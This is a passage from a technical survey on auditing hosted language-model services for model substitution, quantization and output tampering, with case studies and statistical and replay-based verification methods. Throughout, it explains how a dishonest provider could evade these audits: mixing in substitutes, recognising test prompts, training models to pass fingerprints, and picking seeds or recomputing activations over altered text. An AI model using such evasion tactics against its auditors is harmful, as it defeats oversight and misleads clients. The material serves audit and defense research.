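Standard software is a less plausible explanation when a host makes half as many tool calls as Moonshot, or nearly twice as many. But the test can't show whether the cause is a wrong setting, undisclosed quantization or a different model.

Moonshot later expanded the verifier to six tests, which it announced alongside its K2.6 model in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It had found "widespread" differences between its own service and other hosts, and traced a significant share of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. One new test uses long mathematics problems, because quantization errors that don't show up in short replies can accumulate over a long one. The six tests take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is more computing than most clients would use to check a supplier.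 Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement gives scores only for its own service.

Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the results, since it competes with the hosts it grades. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the verifier as a way to choose a provider and promotes the company's official service on the same page. Because the test program and half of the test requests are public, customers and hosts can run much of the comparison themselves, but a dishonest host could also use the public requests to recognise the test.

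### Serving bugs at Anthropic

Three bugs degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Although they were accidents rather than tampering, they suggest how long a change that affects few requests can last, even when the company running the servers wants to find it.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first bug began on August 5 and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse replies. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, and some had many, because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before.

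The other two bugs began in late August. The first occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. The second, in the step that picks out the most likely tokens, sometimes dropped the most likely one. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

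Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the complaints it usually receives, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. It fixed the routing on September 4, 30 days after the bug began. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the matter as resolved on September 17, the day the full explanation appeared.

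Anthropic's internal tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations with errors. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not suggest a single cause.

Tampering with 0.8% of replies could have gone unnoticed among the same complaints, and tampering with far fewer would have produced hardly any complaints. Unlike Anthropic's engineers, an outside client cannot inspect the servers or compare its experience with that of millions of other users. It also cannot confirm Anthropic's statement that the company never lowers a model's quality because of demand or the time of day.

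### The change to Grok's prompt

The second unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, in May 2025, became known much faster. xAI said in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* that someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change instructed the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X to give a particular response on a political topic.

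Grok discussed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions that had nothing to do with politics, including a request to confirm a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions until late the following day, when it gave an explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that whoever changed the prompt had got around its review process. xAI promised further checks but did not name the person responsible.

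Users caught this change quickly because the replies were public and plainly off-topic. If the instruction had taken effect only when someone asked about South Africa, Grok would have seemed to just have a strong opinion, and the change might have lasted much longer. In a private conversation, only one person would have seen each reply.

### How common tampering is

Of these cases, only the two relay studies allow even a rough count, and each covers a narrow market. Zhang and colleagues chose three services for their popularity and range of models. Liu and colleagues tested far more relays, but their result is a share of relays, not of requests. The nine malicious relays affected much less than 2% of the traffic through such services if they had few users, or more if one of them was popular. Neither study tested the official services of large developers for tampering.

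Both are also limited to tampering that researchers can detect from their own accounts. If a relay alters one in 10,000 tool calls at random, a researcher who sends 200 requests that each produce a tool call has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the relay targets only one company's account, a researcher using a different account will see nothing wrong.

The targeted company might not notice either. Models make mistakes, so if a payment goes to the wrong account or a program contains a security hole, the company would naturally blame the model. It has only the text it received and cannot tell from that whether the model made an error or someone else edited the output. Some incidents that clients have attributed to unreliable AI could therefore have been tampering, and there is no way to estimate how many.

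None of these investigations found a large provider altering a few outputs to harm a chosen client. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because none used a method likely to find it.

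## Testing a service from its outputs alone

A client may have only the text that a service returns and some replies from a source it trusts, such as its own copy of an open-weight model or the developer's official service. The same model can reply differently to the same prompt, so a difference between two replies proves little. But with many replies from each source, the client can test statistically whether both sets come from the same distribution.

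The false alarm rate of such a test is the probability that it flags an honest service. The auditor usually fixes this rate in advance at 5% or 1%. The test's power is the probability that it flags a service that really differs. A low false alarm rate alone does not make a test useful, because a test that never flags anything has a rate of zero and no power.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Later tests build on the one that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed for services running Meta's Llama models. Counting exact matches between the two sources would not work, because even the same model rarely writes the same 50 tokens twice under random sampling. Instead, they measure how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions where both have the same token. A similarity measure of this kind is called a string kernel. The test statistic,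 an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \bar{k}_{\text{ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{service}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\bar{k}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average similarity of two trusted replies, $\bar{k}_{\text{service}}$ that of two replies from the service, and $\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$ that of one reply from each.

Suppose the trusted model writes "the red car" and "the red van", while the service writes "a blue car" and "a blue van". Two replies from the same source have two matching words, while replies from different sources have an average of half a matching word, so the statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sources had the same distribution, the statistic would average zero over many samples. To see how large a value could arise by chance, the auditor can pool all the replies, shuffle them into two new groups and recompute the statistic,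 perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the service fails the test.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It usually detected a complete change of model, though power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

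Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged a service only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and 11 of the 31 did. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from the original's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass is weak evidence of full precision.

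A failed test doesn't reveal its cause either. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the string-kernel test to a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and the test flagged the service every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

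### Ranking one reply against a hundred

Zhu and colleagues wanted a test that sends each prompt to the service only once, because a provider could easily notice the same prompt arriving ten times. Their method needs a local copy of the model and works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the service an ordinary user's prompt and gets one reply. The local copy generates 100 replies to the same prompt.
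2. The local copy scores all 101 replies. At each position it ranks every possible token from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. A three-token reply with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3 = 0.46. Higher scores mean more surprising text.
3. The auditor finds where the service's reply falls among the local ones. If it scores higher than 83 of them and ties with four, its position $r$ is a random number between 0.83 and 0.87.
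4. The auditor repeats this for 100 prompts. If the service is honest, the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompts were.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest position. Each term in the sum compares a position with the value it would have if the positions were evenly spaced. The service fails if $W$ exceeds a threshold that an honest service would exceed 5% of the time. An audit needs 100 paid requests and 10,000 local replies, each of at most 30 tokens in these experiments.

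The researchers tested services that used a quantized model for a share of requests, from none to all, and averaged the power over that range. A test that flagged services at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Quantized model | Rank test | String-kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
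| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test did no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. Their text is so similar to that of the original models that 100 short replies contain almost no evidence of the change. The test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

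### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Both of these tests compare ordinary text. Bruckner instead asks questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100", because LLMs don't choose randomly and their biases differ between models. In 30 attempts at that question, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

The full set has ten questions, including requests for a colour, a city and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. To enrol a model, the auditor puts these 40 questions to a trusted service, normally 30 times each, and records how often each answer occurs. To check another service, the auditor asks some or all of the questions again and compares the frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

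$$\text{JSD}(p,p')=\frac12\sum_a p_a\log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a}+\frac12\sum_a p'_a\log_2\frac{p'_a}{m_a}$$

where $p_a$ and $p'_a$ are the frequencies of answer $a$ at the two services and $m_a$ is their average. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the services have no answers in common. The auditor averages it over the questions and accepts the service if the average is below a threshold.

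Bruckner tested this on 165 models available through OpenRouter. A stricter threshold catches more substitutes but rejects more honest services. The two error rates were equal at 7.3% with all 40 questions and at 10.6% with eight questions, or about 120 requests. An audit with 16 questions takes 240 requests and costs from hundredths of a cent to a few cents.

An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for initial screening but too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 services used a substitute, the test would flag about 46 of them and about 69 of the 950 honest ones, so 60% of its flags would be wrong.

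The 7.3% also comes from favourable conditions, since Bruckner compared two halves of the same set of answers from each model. Changing the host shifts the answers too. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between two hosts of the same model and 0.46 between different models. The method relies on an immediate answer, so it can't be used on models that always reason first, such as GPT-6 Astra.

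The measured error rates apply only to the least capable of Bruckner's three kinds of adversary, a provider that substitutes another model without adapting to the test. For a provider that recognises known test prompts, Bruckner proposes rewording the questions for every audit, but has not tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording. The method has no separate defence against a provider that imitates the promised model's answer frequencies.

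Another fingerprint, *KBF* (2026), uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models tend to give different answers. In a test on 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 honest controls, although with so few controls the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. Like Bruckner's method, it can test a relay selling a closed model by comparing the relay's answers with those of the developer's official service.

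If the developer itself might be tampering, an outsider has no independent reference and can only watch for changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do this with prompts that leave the model's two most likely next tokens almost tied, because even a slight change to the model then alters how often each one appears. Their method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier ones, but it cannot detect tampering that began before the first measurement, and it also flags honest updates.

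### When only some replies come from a substitute

A provider can weaken most of these tests by using the substitute model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues compared several kinds of test against this tactic. For the string-kernel test, they mixed replies from an 8-bit Llama model with replies from the original. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate was below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit version.

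Some other text tests failed even without mixing. Classifiers trained to distinguish an original model's writing from that of its 8-bit version were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, did little better. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version 77.84%. Comparing replies at temperature 0 had the opposite problem. It would have flagged every service, because no service's output exactly matched that of a local copy across 100 prompts.

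Log-probabilities were the most informative because even small changes in the weights alter them. However, an honest provider's log-probabilities also vary slightly between GPUs and software versions, the auditor needs the model's weights for comparison, and a provider can stop returning log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method then available could reliably detect a provider determined to cheat.

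A provider that uses a weaker model for only a small share of requests lowers its benchmark score only slightly. Suppose the promised model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly and the substitute answers 60%. If the provider uses the substitute for 10% of requests, the expected score falls to 78%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so a two-point drop is weak evidence of substitution.

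More generally, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average scores of substitute and honest replies. If a share $q$ of replies comes from the substitute, the overall average shifts by $q\Delta$. When individual scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ scores typically varies by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 95% require the shift to be about 3.3 times as large as this variation, so

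$$n \approx \frac{10.8\,\sigma^2}{q^2\Delta^2}$$

Reducing $q$ to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of replies needed by 100.

The string-kernel and rank tests follow the same rule because both measure a squared distance between distributions, which mixing multiplies by $q^2$. At a substitution rate of $q = 20\%$, the squared distance is only 4% of its value under full substitution, which explains why the string-kernel test failed in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

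### Counting unusual replies

An auditor can do better if the substitute sometimes writes text that the promised model would almost never produce. Averaging such a reply with hundreds of ordinary ones hides it, so the auditor instead sets a high threshold and counts the replies beyond it. Let $a$ be the share of the substitute's replies that exceed the threshold, and assume for now that honest replies never do. The chance of finding at least one among $n$ replies is $1-(1-qa)^n$. This reaches 95% when

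$$n \approx \frac{3}{qa}$$

Dividing $q$ by ten now multiplies $n$ by only ten. The table compares the two approaches, assuming $\Delta = \sigma$ for the average and $a = 0.5$ for the count. The first and last rows match the two hypothetical providers described earlier, one substituting 30% of a million replies and the other altering ten.

| Substitution rate $q$ | Replies needed, using the average | Replies needed, counting unusual ones | Honest replies that may exceed the threshold |
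|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 20 | 1 in 400 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 60 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1% | 108,000 | 600 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 0.001% | 108 billion | 600,000 | 1 in 12 million |

The advantage depends on the condition in the last column. If the auditor flags a service over a single reply that exceeds the threshold, honest replies must almost never exceed it, or the false alarm rate will rise above 5%. If honest replies sometimes exceed it, the auditor has to check whether more replies do so than normal. When the substitution rate $q$ is well below the share of honest replies that exceed the threshold, the number of replies needed again grows as $1/q^2$. For example, if 1% of honest replies exceed the threshold and $q$ is 0.1%, the auditor needs about 430,000 replies instead of 6,000.

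Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, proved a version of this result and tested it on 17 models available through OpenRouter. They asked each model for random strings and simulated services that mixed two models. For pairs that were different enough, a typical mixture took roughly 64 requests to distinguish from honest service at a 5% substitution rate, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and eight at 40%, in proportion to $1/q$. The version of their audit designed to control false alarms on live services needs more requests, and the number scales as $1/q^2$. With 80 requests and a 30% substitution rate, it had an average power of 85% and a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs because the models were too hard to tell apart.

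Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, apply the same idea to replies to ordinary prompts. A local copy of the promised model measures how surprising each token is, as minus the logarithm of its probability. For each reply they compute

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is the surprise the model would expect there and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. A reply with $z = 3$ is three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The auditor counts the replies above 3.

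Honest services can also produce surprising text if they use a different temperature, a hidden system prompt or a penalty on repeated words. The method first finds the temperature at which the average $z$ is closest to zero, which removes shifts that affect all replies. It then sets the permitted number of unusual replies by simulating 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. When these simulations omitted repetition penalties, the test flagged the official service of Qwen's developer in 27% of audits.

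With penalties included, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary services running a Qwen or Gemma model. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, plus two to eight minutes on one GPU. Power depended heavily on the substitute. These results are for Qwen3.8-27B, with replies of up to 400 tokens:

| Substitute | 5% of replies | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
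| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show two companies serving the same older model, so how a company serves a substitute can matter as much as which model it chooses. When Mei and colleagues adapted the string-kernel and rank tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither had any power at a 10% substitution rate. Their own test treats lower precision as legitimate, and services using 4-bit weights almost always passed on short replies.

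In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a test based on the accuracy of answers also failed to detect a related model, even when that model supplied a substantial share of the answers. A provider trying to cut costs could well choose such a substitute, because an older or smaller model from the same family is cheap and customers are less likely to notice it.

An auditor also has to decide which differences matter. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a score based on exact token probabilities flagged a change of temperature in every session. A classifier trained to recognise models is less sensitive to such settings, so it may also miss a change that the client cares about.

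### What these tests cannot establish

No test of this kind can show that a particular reply is genuine, because the result describes a whole batch, and even an honest provider's batches contain unusual replies. For 200 replies, Mei and colleagues' method permits between five and eight unusual ones, depending on the model and the type of request, so a client who finds only one has no grounds to accuse the provider.

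An altered reply may not look unusual. Suppose someone replaces one token in a 400-token reply with a token to which the model assigned a probability of one in a million. If the variance $\sigma_t^2$ averages 0.5 per token, this raises $z$ by only about 1, far below the threshold of 3. If the provider instead reruns the promised model until it recommends a favoured supplier, that model has still generated all of the text. The client would have to ask the same question many times to notice that this supplier comes up too often.

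Passing a test does not show that a service is honest, even for the requests in the test. Zhang and colleagues, who used the string-kernel test to audit shadow APIs, warn against treating a pass as certification. A dishonest provider can also deliberately match some statistics. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model until its replies were, on average, as surprising as the original's, and a detector based on that average did little better than chance. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite another experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits. Checking each token against a shared random seed gives a provider much less room to manipulate the results, but it requires the provider to cooperate on normal requests.

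Finally, a provider can pass any number of tests if it recognises the test requests and answers them with the promised model. Tests that repeat a few prompts are the easiest to recognise. The rank test avoids repetition and uses prompts that resemble normal traffic, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knew how it worked. Hiding test requests among a client's real ones makes them harder to recognise, though a provider may still identify the auditor by its account or network address.

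## Checking outputs against a trusted copy of the model

Someone who holds the model's weights can check individual replies with replay, which runs the prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model. This verifier could be a client using an open-weight model, an auditor, or the provider checking its own servers for intruders and bugs.

Rounding varies between machines even when providers run the model correctly, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. Some methods compare records of the model's internal state, which the provider sends with the reply. Token-DiFR instead checks each token choice and needs only the text and the random seed.

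### Comparing internal states

As an LLM processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer's list has 4,096 numbers, and the model computes the logits directly from them. Different weights give different activations, so a close match between the provider's activations and the trusted copy's is strong evidence that the promised model processed the text.

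*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2024, describes an early method of this kind that looks only at the prompt. The provider runs the promised model on the prompt, passes the last layer's activations through a small extra network and returns the resulting 1,024 numbers. The client's software predicts a label from these numbers and compares it with the label it calculates from the prompt and a secret. A platform trains the extra network and the label predictor on the promised model's activations, so another model's activations usually give the wrong label. In a version without the secret, a provider could skip the model and search for numbers that passed, which worked 99.9% of the time. With the secret, the protocol wrongly flagged honest providers on 3.0% to 4.4% of queries and missed smaller substitute models on at most 2.4%.

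After seeing roughly 400 to 800 prompts under one secret, a provider could train an adapter that made a smaller model's activations pass about half the time, so the platform has to keep changing secrets and eventually retrain the networks. A more basic weakness is that a provider could run the promised model on the prompt but use a cheaper one to generate the reply. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) makes the related criticism that SVIP computes its numbers after the provider has served the answer, so they don't tie the provider to that answer. The paper's own scheme makes the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features before the verifier asks about any part of it.

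TOPLOC, the fingerprint scheme mentioned earlier, also covers the reply. The provider would need 262 kilobytes to store Llama's last-layer activations in full for every 32 new tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes. It keeps only the largest activations because rounding affects them least, while a small one may be exactly zero in one run and not in the next.

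TOPLOC also avoids storing the positions of these activations by fitting a polynomial through them. In the earlier five-number example, the two largest were −3.1 in second position and 5.4 in fourth. The line $y = 4.25x - 11.6$ passes through both points, so the provider can send just 4.25 and −11.6. A verifier whose largest activations are also second and fourth gets −3.1 and 5.4 from the line, close to its own values. If a different model had its largest activations in first and fifth position, the line would give −7.35 and 9.65, which probably wouldn't match that model's values. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points and 128 two-byte coefficients, using whole-number arithmetic to avoid further rounding. The verifier rejects the record if too many values differ in their power of two, or if the mean or median error in the remaining digits is too large.

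Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models, and it detected every change of model, prompt or precision they tried, with no false alarms across different GPUs. However, they list 8-bit inference and compressed caches among its limitations, and Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC, which uses a single threshold for all models, misses small changes such as quantization.

Log-probabilities can serve the same purpose without changes to the inference software. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check built for Inference.net, a network in which anyone with a GPU can serve models. The provider returns the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, about 25 to 31 bytes per token. The verifier picks ten positions at random, recomputes their log-probabilities and keeps the tokens that appear on both lists. It then compares the two sets of values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov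 test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Both sides have processed the same text, so honest values nearly coincide and the p-value is close to 1. LOGIC therefore rejects anything below 0.95, whereas most tests reject only when the p-value is very low. Honest machines running a three-billion-parameter Llama model had p-values above 0.999, compared with about 0.15 for an 8-bit version and about 0.006 for a one-billion-parameter substitute.

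TOPLOC fingerprints the newly generated tokens, and Ong and colleagues report that a parallel pass can validate records made during token-by-token generation. Singh criticises TOPLOC for checking only how the provider processed the prompt, but that description fits SVIP better.

Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, uses all the activations instead of the largest ones. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, and each multiplies its activations by it. If $a$ is the provider's list and $\hat a$ the verifier's, the score is

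$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

the distance between the two results. $P$ can shrink thousands of activations to as few as two or eight numbers, each a random mixture of all of them. By a theorem known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections roughly preserve the distances between lists, so a different model should still stand out.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a batch from the altered service scores higher than one from an honest service, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Activation-DiFR also sends less data than TOPLOC. In the hardest test, where the provider and verifier used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

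### Reconstructing a text and generating it

These fingerprints show that the promised model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider can run the promised model once over any text and send the genuine activations from that pass. Suppose the model writes an instruction to pay one account and the provider substitutes another account number. The original fingerprints would no longer match from the altered digits onward, but the provider can make new ones from the altered text, and every activation will then match the verifier's. TOPLOC, LOGIC and Activation-DiFR would all accept the altered instruction.

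Karvonen and colleagues argue that the fingerprints still remove the main financial reason to cheat, because the provider has to run the promised model anyway, but a parallel pass over a finished text costs less than generating it. A provider could generate text with an 8-billion-parameter model and then run the promised 70-billion-parameter model over the result. At the cost ratios given earlier, the computing would cost about 31% to 44% as much as honest inference, although both models would have to stay in memory. Song's claim that recomputing a compliant record afterwards costs at least as much as honest inference applies to a stricter record, which must also show that the tokens followed the promised sampling rule.

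For a targeted tamperer the cost hardly matters, since ten altered replies need only ten extra passes.

### Checking the choice of token

The verifier also has to check sampling to tell whether the model wrote a text. The seeded procedure described earlier, which picks the token with the largest sum of logit and noise, is called Gumbel-max sampling. A verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise and work out which token the provider should have picked.

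Token-DiFR scores each token by how far it fell short of that choice:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

where $t^*$ is the token the provider returned, $\hat t$ is the token the verifier would have picked, $\ell$ and $g$ are the verifier's logits and noise terms, and $T$ is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero.

Suppose a model sampling at temperature 1 is about to name one of three suppliers. Its logits give A a probability of 70%, B 20% and C 10%.

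| Next token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Sum | Score if returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 0 |
| B | 1.75 | 1.10 | 2.85 | 0.55 |
| C | 1.05 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 2.65 |

Only A is correct given the seed. A verifier without the seed could not object to any of the three, because the model outputs each of them some of the time. On another GPU, the logits for A and B might be 2.98 and 1.77, but A would still win by 0.51. An honest provider would return B only if rounding shifted the difference between the two logits by more than 0.55.

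Many services also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If the provider returns a token that the verifier would have discarded, the score is infinite. Token-DiFR therefore caps all scores at a chosen maximum to stop a few extreme values from dominating the average.

### Thresholds and sample sizes

The verifier sets the threshold by running the promised model on trusted machines and replaying the results. It divides the tokens from these runs into batches, averages the scores in each, and chooses a threshold that few of the batches exceed. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three models with 2,000 prompts, using two types of GPU and several ways of dividing the work between them. They then altered one setting at a time.

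The provider's token usually matches the verifier's even when the provider is cheating, because at most positions one token is almost certain to be chosen whatever the sampling noise. In most honest setups, at least 98% of tokens matched, compared with 92% to 93% with 4-bit weights and 76% to 85% with the wrong seed. A matching token gives no sign of quantization, so the verifier needs many tokens to detect a difference.

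The following results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. They are on the same scale as the AUC but cover only performance at false alarm rates below 1%.

| Change by the provider | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 1.000 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.998 | 0.587 | 1.000 |
| Wrong seed | 0.506 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
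| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.507 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Activation-DiFR did no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed or a wrong temperature, since neither affects how the model processes a finished text. Token-DiFR detected the wrong seed easily. It also detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC of 0.9993 across all false alarm rates, but needed thousands of tokens to detect the 8-bit cache.

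Token-DiFR missed the small temperature change because the honest batches came from a mixture of machines, which widened the range of normal scores. When the verifier used the same GPU type, setup and software as the provider, it could detect even that change from a few thousand tokens. Software can matter more than hardware. An honest copy of the Qwen model running on Hugging Face's software had an average score of 0.06, higher than the 0.05 of a 4-bit copy on vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group for this reason. If they had included them, the threshold would have been loose enough for a heavily quantized model to pass. A client therefore has to decide which implementations count as the promised service before using scores to detect departures from it.

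### One altered reply

Quantization affects every reply slightly, so 10,000 tokens from any 25 replies can serve as evidence of it. As Karvonen and colleagues note, a test of that size evaluates the batch as a whole and does not verify each reply.

Suppose the provider generates 24 of those replies honestly but recommends supplier B in the other, where the seed would have produced A. If it then lets the model continue normally, every later token fits the text before it. The only trace is one score of 0.55, which raises the average over 10,000 tokens by 0.000055. In the tests on Llama, the average over that many honest tokens typically varied by about 0.0004 by chance.

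Looking for individual high scores works better than averaging. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the model's top two. On the Qwen model, the average score missed the bug, but a score that ignored all but the largest deviations detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. However, that sample contained about 100 affected tokens, and a targeted tamperer may need to change only one.

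Honest replies contain mismatches too. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest replies of up to 512 tokens from four models. Depending on the model, 41% to 87% of the replies had at least one token that differed from the replay. Most of these mismatches occurred at near-ties. Where the two leading sums were closest, 10% to 40% of tokens differed, compared with fewer than 0.1% where they were furthest apart.

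A score of 0.55 is unusual for a single honest token, but a whole reply is more likely to contain one. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Llama, with the same GPU type on both sides, one honest token in 1,000 scored above 0.12 and one in 10,000 scored above 1.93. If such tokens occur independently, somewhere between 4% and 33% of honest 400-token replies contain a score of 0.55 or more. The evidence is much stronger if the verifier decides in advance to check only the supplier's name, because the check then has one chance of a false alarm instead of 400.

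An implausible token is easier to judge. Suppose the provider changes the package name "requests" to "reqeusts" at a point where the model is almost certain of the correct spelling and gives the wrong one a probability of one in a million. The two logits differ by about 14, and the score before capping will usually be close to that. Only one in 100,000 honestly generated Llama tokens scored above 4.3. A text-only test would probably miss this change, as calculated earlier, but a replay locates the exact word.

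Honest tokens can also receive infinite scores. The verifier would have discarded about four in 10,000 honest Llama tokens, probably because a tiny numerical difference put them on the other side of the cutoff. Before accusing a provider over an infinite score, the verifier should check whether the token only just missed the cutoff or was never a realistic candidate.

If a tamperer repeatedly makes plausible changes, the evidence can add up across replies. The monitor designed by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues starts at 1 and multiplies its value by some factor after each reply. Suppose at most 10% of honest replies contain a mismatch that is too large to be a near-tie. The monitor could multiply by 2.8 after a reply with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after one without. For honest replies the average factor is then at most

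$$0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$$

and a theorem guarantees that the value has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. If half of the replies contain a large mismatch, it will typically reach 200 after about 13 replies.

The real monitor adjusts its factors over time and combines seven definitions of a large mismatch. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it on an attacker who hid data in word choices without knowing the seed. The monitor raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms in simulated runs of 250 honest replies. But a single altered reply would raise the value at most once, and later honest replies would bring it back down.

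### How much freedom the seed leaves

A seed check offers little protection if the provider can choose the seed after reading the prompt. The provider could try seeds until the model recommended supplier B, then report that seed, and the reply would pass a replay. To prevent this, the client can choose the seed, or the provider can commit to one before seeing the prompt.

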